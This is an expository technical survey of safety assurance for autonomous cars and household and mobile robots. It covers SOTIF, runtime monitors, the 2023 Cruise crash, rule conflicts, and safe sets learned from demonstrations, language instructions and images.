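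The standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the standard.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Following a car on a dry road in daylight | Fog in which the detector is known to miss lorries |
| **Unknown** | A carnival float that nobody tested, which the car treats as an obstacle | Glare at a certain sun angle, before anybody has noticed the problem |

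Engineers can address known unsafe scenarios by improving the system, making the specification more precise or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road trials. *What is SOTIF*, published by Ansys, which sells simulation software, gives priority to making unknown scenarios known so that engineers can deal with them.

Nobody can list the unknown unsafe scenarios in advance, because recognising a scenario as dangerous makes it known. Engineers also can't test every combination of conditions, since twenty conditions with five levels each make about 95 trillion combinations. Testing conditions one at a time isn't enough, because the danger may lie in a combination. The glare that made the landing system fail required both a certain brightness and a certain sun angle. Li and colleagues found it through a systematic search, but they had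 first chosen to vary light and sun angle.

Testing reduces unknown hazards slowly if they are numerous and individually rare. Suppose a thousand remain and a car meets each of them once every 100 million kilometres on average, so that it meets one of the thousand every 100,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drives 10 million kilometres will meet about 95 different hazards. If the engineers fix all 95, the rest together will still occur about once every 110,000 kilometres. The same test would work far better if a few common hazards caused most of the danger, but the engineers do not know beforehand which case applies.

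Developers can estimate how much danger remains from how often new hazards turn up. After 3 million kilometres without a new hazard, they can be 95 per cent confident that new ones occur less than once per million kilometres on similar roads. Deaths require far more driving to assess. Hsieh cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to show that it matches the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States. ISO is revising the standard, and the new version was a working draft in July 2026.

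### Monitors for the proof's assumptions

Testing will leave some hazards undiscovered, so engineers also want to know during operation whether the assumptions still hold. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks this.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, plan one for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. They had proved that a model of the vehicle neither loses the pipe nor hits an obstacle, given assumptions that include these:

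- The vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, within an error bound.
- The measured distance to an obstacle is wrong by at most ε.
- The detector misses no obstacle.
- The detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

The monitor cannot check the second assumption directly, because that would require knowing the true distance, and the vehicle has only its sonar. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose estimating the probability that each assumption holds and combining the estimates. The result is meant to be a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, since breaking an assumption does not always cause harm. For example, an error in the measured distance does not matter when the detector reports no obstacle, because the controller is not using the distance.

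The assumptions that matter depend on what the detector reports. If it reports nothing, the danger is a missed obstacle, and if it reports something, the danger is a false alarm. Ruchkin and colleagues explain this correctly, but their formula swaps the two cases. A monitor built from it would ignore missed obstacles exactly when the detector reports nothing, so a monitor's formula needs as much checking as any other specification.

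Some violations leave evidence in a signal the system can trust. If a strong current pushes the underwater vehicle off course, the monitor can compare the vehicle's motion with the model's prediction. A blurred sonar image suggests the distance estimate is unreliable. If radar shows an object that the camera software does not report, at least one of them is wrong. But when every sensor misses the lorry in the fog, the readings can be identical to those from an empty road, and then no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that not every verified property can be monitored directly while the system runs.

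The simulator recorded the true states, so Miao and colleagues could see from the logs that the contract had failed in the 12 scenarios they could not correct. The car did not have this record, so its controller kept choosing the riskiest state from a range that did not contain the true one.

Much of the other recent work deals with how to respond to violations that monitors can detect. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links each monitor to the design-time assumption it checks, so engineers can trace an alarm to the part of the safety case that is no longer supported. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) uses monitors that also account for the time between sensor readings. A car moving at 20 metres per second with ten readings a second travels 2 metres between readings.

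### Whether there is time to respond

An alarm is useful only if the system can still avoid the harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that for every monitored condition, designers specify the signal, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event.

For the car, the deadline follows from the safe set. Let τ be the time from the moment an assumption fails until the car starts to brake. The car travels a further vτ in that time, so the condition becomes

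d̂ ≥ v²/(2b) + e + vτ

With e = 2 metres and τ = 0.5 seconds, the car needs a reading of at least 45.3 metres. A monitor that waits for more readings before raising the alarm will give fewer false alarms, but each extra tenth of a second adds 2 metres to that minimum.

The car has plenty of time to slow down when fog thickens over ten minutes, but much less when it approaches the lorry. If the detector doesn't find the lorry until it is 25 metres away, the car hits it at 10 metres per second even with full braking. The car may then register an error that was undetectable a second earlier, but too late to avoid the collision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests also watching for gradual signs, such as a safety filter that steps in more and more often, because these can show that margins are shrinking before anything fails.

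The response also has to work without the assumption that failed. When a monitor detects poor visibility, the car can slow down, since its brakes are unaffected. A loss of grip is harder to handle, because the car may detect it only by braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle, and after half a second the monitor establishes that b is 3, not 6. The car is then 30 metres from the obstacle and needs 57 metres to stop.

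## Hazards in open environments that a fixed rule misses

A robot with good sensors and reliable brakes can obey its rule exactly and still cause harm, as the corridor robot did when its wheel caught the child's scarf. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases as thought experiments about a household robot called Tony. It is a position paper without experiments of its own, so the cases illustrate how a rule can fail but don't measure how often robots fail this way.

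The paper separates *protection validity* from *protection viability*. Validity means that the constraints the robot enforces still express what its owners want protected, given the present situation and what has happened before. Viability means that the robot still has a justified way to satisfy those constraints. A control-invariant set provides viability for the load and surroundings its designers had in mind, but it does not show that the constraints are the right ones.

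### Context: the full cup

Suppose a robot carries a cup across a desk and over a laptop. The motion is harmless if the cup is empty, but if it is full, a small jolt can ruin the laptop. The gripper's position and speed are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those variables has to allow both motions or forbid both.

The designers could forbid both by treating every cup as full. This is a minor restriction here, because Tony can go around the laptop. But the worst-case assumption becomes more restrictive with each property they add. Tsai and colleagues mention that metal and plastic pose different risks near a microwave, and that a safe handover depends on who receives the object. A robot that treats every cup as full, hot and metal can never warm up a drink in a microwave or hand a cup to a child.

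The alternative is to add the cup's contents to the state and write the rule "a cup with liquid in it stays away from electronics". Tony then has to know what is in the cup and which objects count as electronics. The designers must also have thought of every such property beforehand.

Tony's sensors may also be unable to detect the property that matters. A hot glass can look almost the same as a cold one. Tsai and colleagues point out that robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks, receive only colour images, depth and the positions of their own joints, although the simulator can represent temperature. Some researchers now use models that infer such properties and rules from images and language, but these models cannot infer a temperature that leaves no visible trace.

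### Indirect effects: the lamp and the pitcher

Someone asks Tony to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Tony keeps its arm well away from the pitcher as it moves the lamp, but the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table.

Jackson's formula shows what went wrong. The requirement R is that the pitcher stays on the table, and the specification S might be that the arm stays at least 10 centimetres away from it. R follows from S only with an environment assertion E, which is true on most tables: nothing moves the pitcher unless the arm touches it.

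The designers could drop the 10 centimetres and give Tony the requirement itself, which is easier to write and right for every table. Tony would then have to predict how each of its motions would affect the pitcher, so its world model would be harder to build because it would have to include the cord and its slack.

Tsai and colleagues use the example to identify which step failed. If Tony never detects that the cord has caught, the failure is in *grounding*, or connecting the rule to the actual objects. If Tony detects the cord and pulls anyway, the failure is in a later step, which could be predicting the effect, forming a constraint or enforcing it. If Tony cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, it should look from another side or ask.

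A proposed test uses pairs of runs. The request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same, and only the cord changes. It pulls the pitcher in one run and lies free in the other. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has ignored the cord, while a robot that refuses both times is safe but not very useful.

### History: the painted cloth

In the third thought experiment, Tony wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, starts to rinse the cloth and is called away. Later, someone asks Tony to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded with no paint showing, and Tony's task record lists the cloth as cleaned. A camera cannot show whether the cloth still has paint in it, because it would look the same if Tony had finished rinsing it.

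Engineers can express rules about order and history in temporal logic. This one needs three statements, each of them true or false at any moment: *paint* (the cloth picks up paint), *clean* (the cloth is clean) and *wipe* (the cloth touches the chair). The rule is

□(paint → (¬wipe W clean))

The part ¬wipe means that the cloth is not touching the chair. W is called "weak until", so ¬wipe W clean means that the cloth does not touch the chair until *clean* is first true, and never touches it if *clean* never becomes true. The arrow means that this restriction applies if the cloth picks up paint. The box means "at every moment", so the restriction applies again whenever the cloth picks up new paint.

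To apply the formula, the designers have to decide which event makes *clean* true. The table shows how the restriction applies over the same afternoon under two different choices.

| Event | *Clean* requires a check of the cloth | *Clean* requires only the start of a rinse |
|---|---|---|
| The cloth picks up paint | Restriction starts | Restriction starts |
| Tony begins to rinse it and leaves | Still in force | Ends |
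| Someone asks for the chair to be wiped | Still in force | None |
| The cloth touches the chair | Violation | No violation |

With W, the rule is purely a safety property, so Tony may leave the cloth dirty for ever as long as it keeps the cloth off the chair. The ordinary "until" would add a liveness property by also requiring Tony to get the cloth clean eventually.

The mathematics of safe sets can handle a rule that depends on history. The designers can add one bit of memory, m, which becomes 1 when the cloth picks up paint and 0 when it is clean. The failure set then contains the states in which m is 1 and the cloth touches the chair. But each added bit doubles the number of states, and somebody has to name each event to be tracked, since a bit for paint does not record grease. Each cloth also needs its own bit, and Tony has to keep track of which cloth is which, or washing one will clear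 the restriction on another that looks like it.

The events must also be observable. According to Tsai and colleagues, a system called Safety Chip uses temporal logic to reject a robot's unsafe high-level actions, but it assumes that its information about the state is correct. SafeManip, a benchmark for robots that handle objects, includes a rule much like the one for the cloth, but it takes the events from a simulator, and nobody supplies them in a real kitchen.

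Tsai and colleagues therefore want the restriction to stay in force until Tony has evidence about that particular cloth, from a new observation, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model. This is the cautious choice, but a robot that is bad at checking cloths will gradually accumulate a pile that it won't use.

### When stopping causes the harm

A robot that is unsure can often stop. Full braking was always the best response for the cars in the earlier examples, but it may not be for a robot carrying a full cup, because braking tilts the surface of the drink. At a steady deceleration of *a* m/s², the surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is *a*/9.8. If the drink spills at more than 5 degrees, a robot that holds the cup upright can brake at no more than 0.86 m/s² without spilling it.

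Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at up to 3 metres per second squared. It can stop within 17 centimetres with an empty cup, but needs 58 centimetres with a full one to avoid a spill. If a person steps out 40 centimetres ahead, the robot with the empty cup can stop before reaching them. The robot with the full cup must brake at 1.25 metres per second squared or more to avoid the person, which tilts the drink's surface by over 7 degrees, and the sudden start of braking adds some sloshing. Both of its rules are valid, but the robot has lost viability because it can no longer satisfy both. Tsai and colleagues say of a similar delivery that a gentler stop can avoid both harms only if it begins earlier.

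Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, tested this on a real arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cylinder 8 centimetres across, filled with water to a depth of 10 centimetres, and was told to stop while moving at about half a metre per second. Their controller models the water as a pendulum and replans the stop 20 times a second, aiming to slow down quickly while keeping the water within 5 degrees of level relative to the container. They compared it with a controller that had the same penalty for jerky motion but no model of the liquid. They also gave their own controller a pendulum of the wrong length to test the effect of a modelling error.

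| Controller | Stopping time | Largest tilt |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the liquid | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct pendulum | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Pendulum 50% too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |
| Pendulum 50% too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |

Without a model of the liquid, the arm spilled the water. The gentler stop took 0.14 seconds longer, which adds 3 to 4 centimetres to the stopping distance if the arm slows evenly. The extra distance is small, but it matters if somebody's hand is 3 centimetres away.

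The result comes from one motion and one container, and it is not a guarantee. The controller heavily penalises exceeding the tilt limit but does not strictly forbid it, and even with the correct pendulum the tilt slightly exceeded 5 degrees. With the pendulum that was too long, the water rose 5.7 millimetres at the wall, so a container filled to within 5 millimetres of the brim would have spilled. A simulation of the same run had predicted a tilt of only 5.5 degrees. Hynninen and Kyrki add that the pendulum's length is hard to calculate for the shapes of many ordinary mugs, and that their method treats all directions as equally hazardous, so the arm could swing the drink towards a person to avoid spilling it.

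Refusing a task does not solve the problem either, because a robot that refuses halfway through is still holding the drink. Tsai and colleagues call it *safe noncompletion* when a robot fails the task but keeps the protection, for instance by putting the drink down away from people. They expect some readers to object that sufficiently capable robots will handle all this without separate safety research. They reply that every robot reaches the limit of its abilities somewhere and can still be safe there. That seems right, though better perception might well remove most of the cases with cords and cloths.

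### The Cruise crash

Driverless cars have a fallback called the *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Cruise driverless car seriously injured a pedestrian while trying to reach this condition.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the crash and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find its technical cause, and Koopman reconstructs the events from their reports. A woman was crossing the street against the signal. The Cruise car sped up from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan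 hit her.

| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over |
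| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable when it published the findings. But according to Koopman, Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane. This is plausible, since stopping from 30 kilometres an hour within 6.6 metres takes braking of about 5 metres per second squared.

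The second movement came from a rule that already took context into account. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the software chose its response to a collision according to who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was. This time the software classified a frontal impact as a lateral one and pulled the car over. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

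In Tsai and colleagues' terms, the protection was viable but not valid. The car was standing still and could have stayed there. A proof that the car never hits anybody would not have helped either, because it had already hit her.

A rule of the same form as the one for the cloth would have covered the case:

□(impact → (¬move W located))

One rule would keep the car still after any impact until somebody knows where everyone nearby is. The car had detected an impact, so this rule would have stopped it from moving even though the car misidentified the type of impact. Koopman recommends a similar rule, with a short wait for remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds and could see from delayed video that the car had hit a pedestrian, but by then it was already moving. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

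The rule can leave a car blocking the road, because sensors work poorly under a car and *located* may stay false until a person arrives. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design. "Do not move" is also wrong in some situations, such as when the impact leaves the car on a railway crossing.

Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, but the company's own estimate makes the hazard look less remote. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove 40,000 miles a year, that would mean one such collision across the fleet every three months to two and a half years. Cruise changed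 the software and reported that the updated car would have stayed still.

Much of this evidence comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. The lawyers interviewed only employees and contractors, and the published version of Exponent's analysis has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

### Conflicting rules

The car on the railway crossing has two sensible rules, not to move after an impact and not to stand on the tracks, and it cannot obey both. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) shows how to merge several rules into one barrier function. If the system must satisfy every rule, the merged function is the smallest of the individual ones, h = min(h₁, h₂, …), which is non-negative only where all of them are. If satisfying any one rule is enough, as when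 a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the merged function is the largest of them. In practice, the method uses smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum. It also assumes that the merged safe set is not empty, and this assumption fails on the railway crossing.

Rules can also conflict in a state that satisfies all of them. Molnar and Ames point out that each barrier condition may permit some action while no single action meets them all. The robot with the full cup, 40 centimetres from a person, had not yet spilled anything or hit anyone, but one rule required braking of at most 0.86 and the other at least 1.25.

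Designers then have to decide which rule gives way. Suppose a parked van blocks part of a narrow street, and a driverless car comes up behind it with three rules:

- *Clearance*: stay at least 1 metre from parked vehicles, since someone may open a door.
- *Line*: do not cross the solid line in the middle of the road.
- *Delay*: do not block the road for more than a minute.

The car is 1.8 metres wide, and there are 2.2 metres between the van and the line. The car can cross the line by 60 centimetres to keep the full one-metre clearance, stay on its own side and pass 40 centimetres from the van, or wait ten minutes for the van to leave. It can satisfy any two of the rules, but not all three. The table covers only the case where nothing is coming the other way.

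| Ranking, most important first | What the car does | What it still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, line, delay | Waits | A metre of clearance, and no crossing of the line |
| Clearance, delay, line | Crosses the line | A metre of clearance, and no long blockage |
| Line, delay, clearance | Squeezes past the van | No crossing of the line, and no long blockage |

When the rules conflict, the car breaks the one ranked lowest. Three manufacturers could rank the same three rules differently, and each could correctly prove that its car follows its own ranking, but only two of the cars would leave a metre of space for a person opening the van's door.

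Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) generalized this idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a possible drive violates it, with zero for full compliance. The rulebook ranks the rules but need not rank every pair. If clearance comes first and the other two rules have no order between them, the car must not squeeze past the van, but it may either wait or cross the line. A regulator could set the rankings that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers.

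If a strict ranking puts the line above delay, the car will wait ten hours rather than cross the line by a centimetre. Designers can avoid this by using weighted penalties, for example 10 points for every metre over the line, 1 point for every minute of waiting after the first, and enough points for lost clearance that the car never squeezes past the van. Crossing by 60 centimetres then adds 6 points, so the car waits only if it expects the van to leave within seven minutes. This is closer to what a sensible driver does, but it no longer guarantees either the line rule or the delay rule, because a large enough improvement on one can outweigh a violation of the other.

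*Least-violation planning* searches for the plan that breaks the rules as little as possible when no plan satisfies them all. *Least-violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* (Tůmová et al., 2013) gives a method for robots that must reach a goal. It finds a route that breaks only the lowest-ranked rules, and for the shortest time. Because the robot must reach the goal, the method doesn't allow the safe noncompletion that Tsai and colleagues want. If the van has broken down and blocks the street all day, such a planner will cross the line or squeeze past. If avoiding delay ranked last and the goal weren't fixed, the car would wait until somebody towed the van.

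## Inferring the safe set from demonstrations, language and images

Designers can rank only the rules they have written, and they won't write one for every cord, cloth and wet floor a robot may meet. Researchers have therefore tried to infer safe sets from recordings of experts, instructions in ordinary language and the robot's camera images. The mathematics for keeping the robot inside the set hardly changes, but the guarantee now also depends on how accurately the set was inferred.

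### Barrier functions from expert data

Engineers often find it hard to guess a barrier function h for a complicated machine, but they may have recordings of someone operating it safely. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) turns such recordings into a barrier function with a proof. The method requires a known model of the dynamics and a geometric rule, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. A person therefore still specifies the constraint set, and the program finds a set inside it that the machine can stay in.

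The recordings contain states and the expert's action in each. The method draws a small ball around every recorded state, and together these balls form the region in which the expert has shown what to do. It labels a thin layer around this region unsafe, simply because the data do not cover it. A program then looks for a function h that meets three conditions:

- At recorded states well inside the region, h is clearly positive.
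- At sample points in the surrounding layer, h is clearly negative.
- At every recorded state, the expert's action satisfies the barrier condition with something to spare.

These conditions apply only at individual points, so the proof also needs a limit on how fast h can change between them. In the first experiment, h had to be −0.3 or lower at every sample in the layer, and no point of the layer was more than 0.033 from a sample, so h is negative throughout the layer as long as it changes by less than 9 per unit of distance. A similar argument extends the barrier condition from the recorded states to the whole region.

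In that experiment, the real constraint allowed any position whose two coordinates were both at most 1. The expert data formed a ring around the origin, and the learned safe set was also a ring, with radii from about 0.23 to about 0.4. The method labelled part of the ring's middle unsafe, although the middle was harmless. In such cases, Robey and colleagues propose counting the middle as safe too if every route from it to real danger passes through the ring.

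The proof needs closely spaced data, so adding variables causes the same difficulty as it does for a reachability grid. Expert demonstrations reduce this difficulty because they stay within a small, useful part of the space. For two simulated aircraft with six variables between them, Robey and colleagues trained one barrier function on runs of an existing controller and another on flights by people playing a web game. For every starting position tested, both functions kept the aircraft apart, though at a greater distance than a barrier derived by hand did. The researchers verified all the conditions of their theorem only for the ring, so the safety of the aircraft was tested but not proven.

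*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to imperfect models and sensors and tests it on camera images in a driving simulator. The guarantee requires bounds on both model error and sensing error, and the sensing bound is as hard to establish as conformance to a perception contract.

### Forbidden or merely slow

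*Constraint inference* tries to recover the constraint from the expert's demonstrations and a reward function, which describes what the expert was trying to achieve, such as arriving quickly. If the expert passed up a route with a much higher reward, the algorithm infers that a constraint ruled it out. It repeatedly finds the highest-reward behaviour that its current constraint allows, then changes the constraint to penalise states that this behaviour visits and the expert does not.

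Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to walk from a gate to a shed along a path that curves round a lawn. Walking straight across at the same speed would take 20 seconds, so the algorithm infers that the lawn is forbidden. But if wet grass halves the person's speed, crossing takes 40 seconds, and anyone in a hurry would use the path even if the lawn were allowed. The recording is the same in both cases, so a robot whose wheels cope well with wet grass could end up with a ban that nobody intended. Conversely, if the engineers wrongly assume that the grass is slow to cross, the algorithm won't infer a ban, even if the owner has just sown the lawn and wants people to stay off it.

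Recording several tasks that share a constraint can help. If the person also goes round the grass when the path takes 60 seconds, slow grass does not explain the detour. Inferring the constraint still depends on knowing the reward, which *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) takes as given. The paper also describes a method by David Lindner and colleagues for unknown rewards, which keeps new behaviour within mixtures of what the experts did. A robot using this method would stay on the path even if nobody knew why the person did.

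### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's brakes

Even with the right reward, the algorithm may not recover the constraint that the expert had in mind. The car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a driver who avoids the wall is never travelling at that speed with only 30 metres left. The recordings therefore contain no such state, and the algorithm marks it as forbidden along with the wall.

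Qadri and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The *backward reachable tube* in their title is the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is everything outside the viability kernel. An expert who avoids only the failure set has the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube, because entering the tube leads to failure, so no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish them. The algorithm recovers the tube if the solver is perfect and the expert's demonstrations cover every state outside the tube.

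The learned tube depends on the machine that was recorded. A constraint learned from a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared would rule out every distance below 66.7 metres at 20 metres per second, and a car that brakes twice as hard would keep twice the distance it needs if it used that constraint. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from a more agile machine can also make a robot too cautious, because the robot has to avoid the whole learned tube and not just the obstacle. If it cannot avoid the tube, the planning problem has no solution.

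The analysis assumes that the new robot plans with its own dynamics. If engineers skip that step and give a car with weak brakes the safe set learned from a car with strong brakes, it could crash, just as a car could in the rain if its designers assumed dry-road braking.

Qadri and colleagues simulated about 200 tasks in which a vehicle had to drive around a circular obstacle. They ran the experiment with an agile vehicle and a sluggish one, and in each case the learned constraint resembled the tube they had computed separately on a grid. The agile vehicle's tube was barely larger than the obstacle. They think this explains why earlier work, which mostly used agile systems, gave the impression that the algorithms recover the failure set itself.

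They suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. For the two cars, this leaves the tube of the car with the stronger brakes, which still forbids being within 33.3 metres of the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The method can't approximate the real obstacle more closely than the most agile demonstrator's constraint does.

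### Instructions in ordinary language

A person who knows about a hazard can describe it to the robot in words. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system in which a user might tell a robot not to go under the standing desk. A language model, GPT-4o, translates the instruction into a template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and limits on speed and turning. Other software finds the object in the camera images and marks it on a map. A predictive filter then overrides the planner when the planner's command would leave too small a safety margin.

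The researchers tested this in 12 simulated environments, with five trials per instruction and a limit of 35 seconds. One baseline was a filter that avoided only physical obstacles. The table shows some of the results.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Rule kept | Rule kept and goal reached | Rule kept by the obstacle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space under an object | Avoid going beneath the table | 100% | 92% | 80% |
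| Distance | Keep 0.25 m from cars | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Speed | Move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 90% | 17% |
| Several at once | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 73% | 33% |
| Hint | Fruit can fall from the trees | 100% | 60% | 0% |

An older language-based filter could handle only instructions to avoid an object or the space beneath it. It often marked too large an area as forbidden, so the robot ran out of time. The newer system had the same problem with hints, reaching the goal in only six of ten trials.

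In the translation step, GPT-4o produced the right constraint in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other 8. But the simulations assumed perfect sensing, and Feng and colleagues state that their filter does not formally guarantee that a safe action will still exist later. They report results from a real robot in only one office scenario, where it stayed out from under the desk.

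The completed template is short enough for the user to check, which matters when an instruction such as "stay away from chairs" leaves the model to supply the distance. But the template has no field for history, so it could not include the rule about the painted cloth.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses models to write the rules. It calls a list of such rules a constitution and introduces ASIMOV, a large set of robot safety questions that combine text and images. The researchers tested several general-purpose models on these questions as baselines, then compared human-written constitutions with generated ones. They found that automatic amendments to either kind could bring a model's answers closer to the benchmark's.

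Amending the rules tends to make them more general. A rule about knives might become one about sharp objects, which also covers broken glass, but a rule to "avoid injury" would leave nearly every decision to the model. A constitution is easy to read, but it does not specify where on the floor the robot must stop. A good score on ASIMOV is therefore evidence about a model's judgement, not a guarantee about the robot's movements.

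### Failures that a classifier can recognise

People can easily see in a photograph that a bag of sweets has spilled, but few could express the spill as a function of the robot's position and speed. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a neural network to identify such failures. Their world model, trained on recorded images and actions, compresses what the robot observes into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe then marks some latent states as failures.

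The last step is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with the world model in place of equations of motion:

V(z) ← min( ℓ(z), maxᵤ E[V(z′)] )

Here z is the latent state, ℓ is the classifier's score, and E is the average over the next states z′ that the world model predicts. The result identifies states in which a spill has become unavoidable, such as just after the arm has jerked up the bottom of an open bag. One latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the researchers approximate V by reinforcement learning. Because the average replaces the earlier version's opponent, a rare but disastrous outcome counts for less. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could use the worst of several predictions instead.

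They tested the method on a simulated car, on a simulated arm that was allowed to push and tilt objects but not topple them, and on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They report an F1 score of 0.984 for the monitor, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy learned by imitation, leaving more than a third. It also corrected a human operator's movements that would have caused a spill, and it worked with bags of other colours.

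Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. If those data include sweets but no coffee, the proof does not cover coffee.

### CORE: from an image to a barrier function

Demonstrations and instructions still have to come from a person who knows the hazard. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system for mobile robots that enter places nobody has described to them. The robot receives only general guidance, such as an instruction to follow pedestrian social norms. CORE builds the safe set in four steps.

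1. *Rules.* A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, looks at the camera image and lists the objects and surfaces that matter. It then labels regions as safe or unsafe using four operators: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. For a wet-floor sign in a corridor, it might propose ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(sign) as unsafe. For a row of traffic cones, BETWEEN(cones) would be unsafe.
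2. *Pixels.* A segmentation model finds each object in the image. AROUND widens the object's outline, and BETWEEN fills the area enclosed by several objects. CORE takes all the safe pixels and removes the unsafe ones.
3. *Floor.* Depth measurements project the pixels onto a map with cells 20 centimetres wide. CORE counts the safe and unsafe points that have fallen in each cell, and treats the cell as safe if at least half of them are safe.
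4. *Barrier.* The function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, negative outside it, and a barrier filter enforces it.

With the researchers' settings, a robot heading straight for the edge may approach at no more than 0.25 metres per second for each metre that remains. A robot moving at its top speed of 0.35 metres per second must therefore start slowing down 1.4 metres from the edge. In the model, the controller sets the robot's speed directly, so the robot can always stop instantly. This assumption is reasonable for a slow robot, but not for a car.

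The counting in the third step smooths out errors, but it can also delay a correction. Suppose each reading adds the same number of points, and the model misses a wet-floor sign three times and then detects it twice. In the cells around the sign, 60 per cent of the points are still labelled safe, so the cells stay in the safe set. Removing them takes two more correct readings.

### The trials and where they failed

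Ravichandran and colleagues simulated a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor area, and ran twelve tasks five times each, for 60 trials. Six tasks were harmless, and success meant reaching the goal. In the other six, the planner tried to take the robot somewhere it should not go, such as between cones, close to a forklift or over a kerb, and success meant preventing the violation.

| Source of the rules | All trials | Harmless tasks | Unsafe tasks |
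|---|---|---|---|
| People who knew the scene | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| A language model that had not seen the scene | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Geometry alone | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

The filter that used only geometry stopped none of the unsafe tasks. Its 50 per cent success rate reflects the design of the test, since a robot that never moved would also succeed in half of the trials. The language model that wrote rules in advance is a more informative comparison. It had the same instructions for reasoning about safety as CORE but no images, and its rules prevented 5 of the 30 violations, while CORE prevented 28.

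On a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6 per cent of 30 laboratory trials, or 13 of 15 harmless tasks and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. With geometry alone, the robot again succeeded in all of the harmless tasks and none of the unsafe ones.

Tsai and colleagues attributed none of CORE's failures to the barrier function, which worked correctly in every trial, including those in which the robot entered a hazard. In two simulated trials, the vision-language model did not supply the right rules in time, and in another, noise in the depth measurements put nonexistent obstacles on the map. During one hospital trial, the model listed a bin and a table and reported no hazards, although a wet-floor sign was visible in the image. On the real robot, one failure came from a rule that was too strict, and the others came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries. The researchers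 conclude that even a reliable filter cannot protect against something its rule does not capture.

### The 90 per cent certificate

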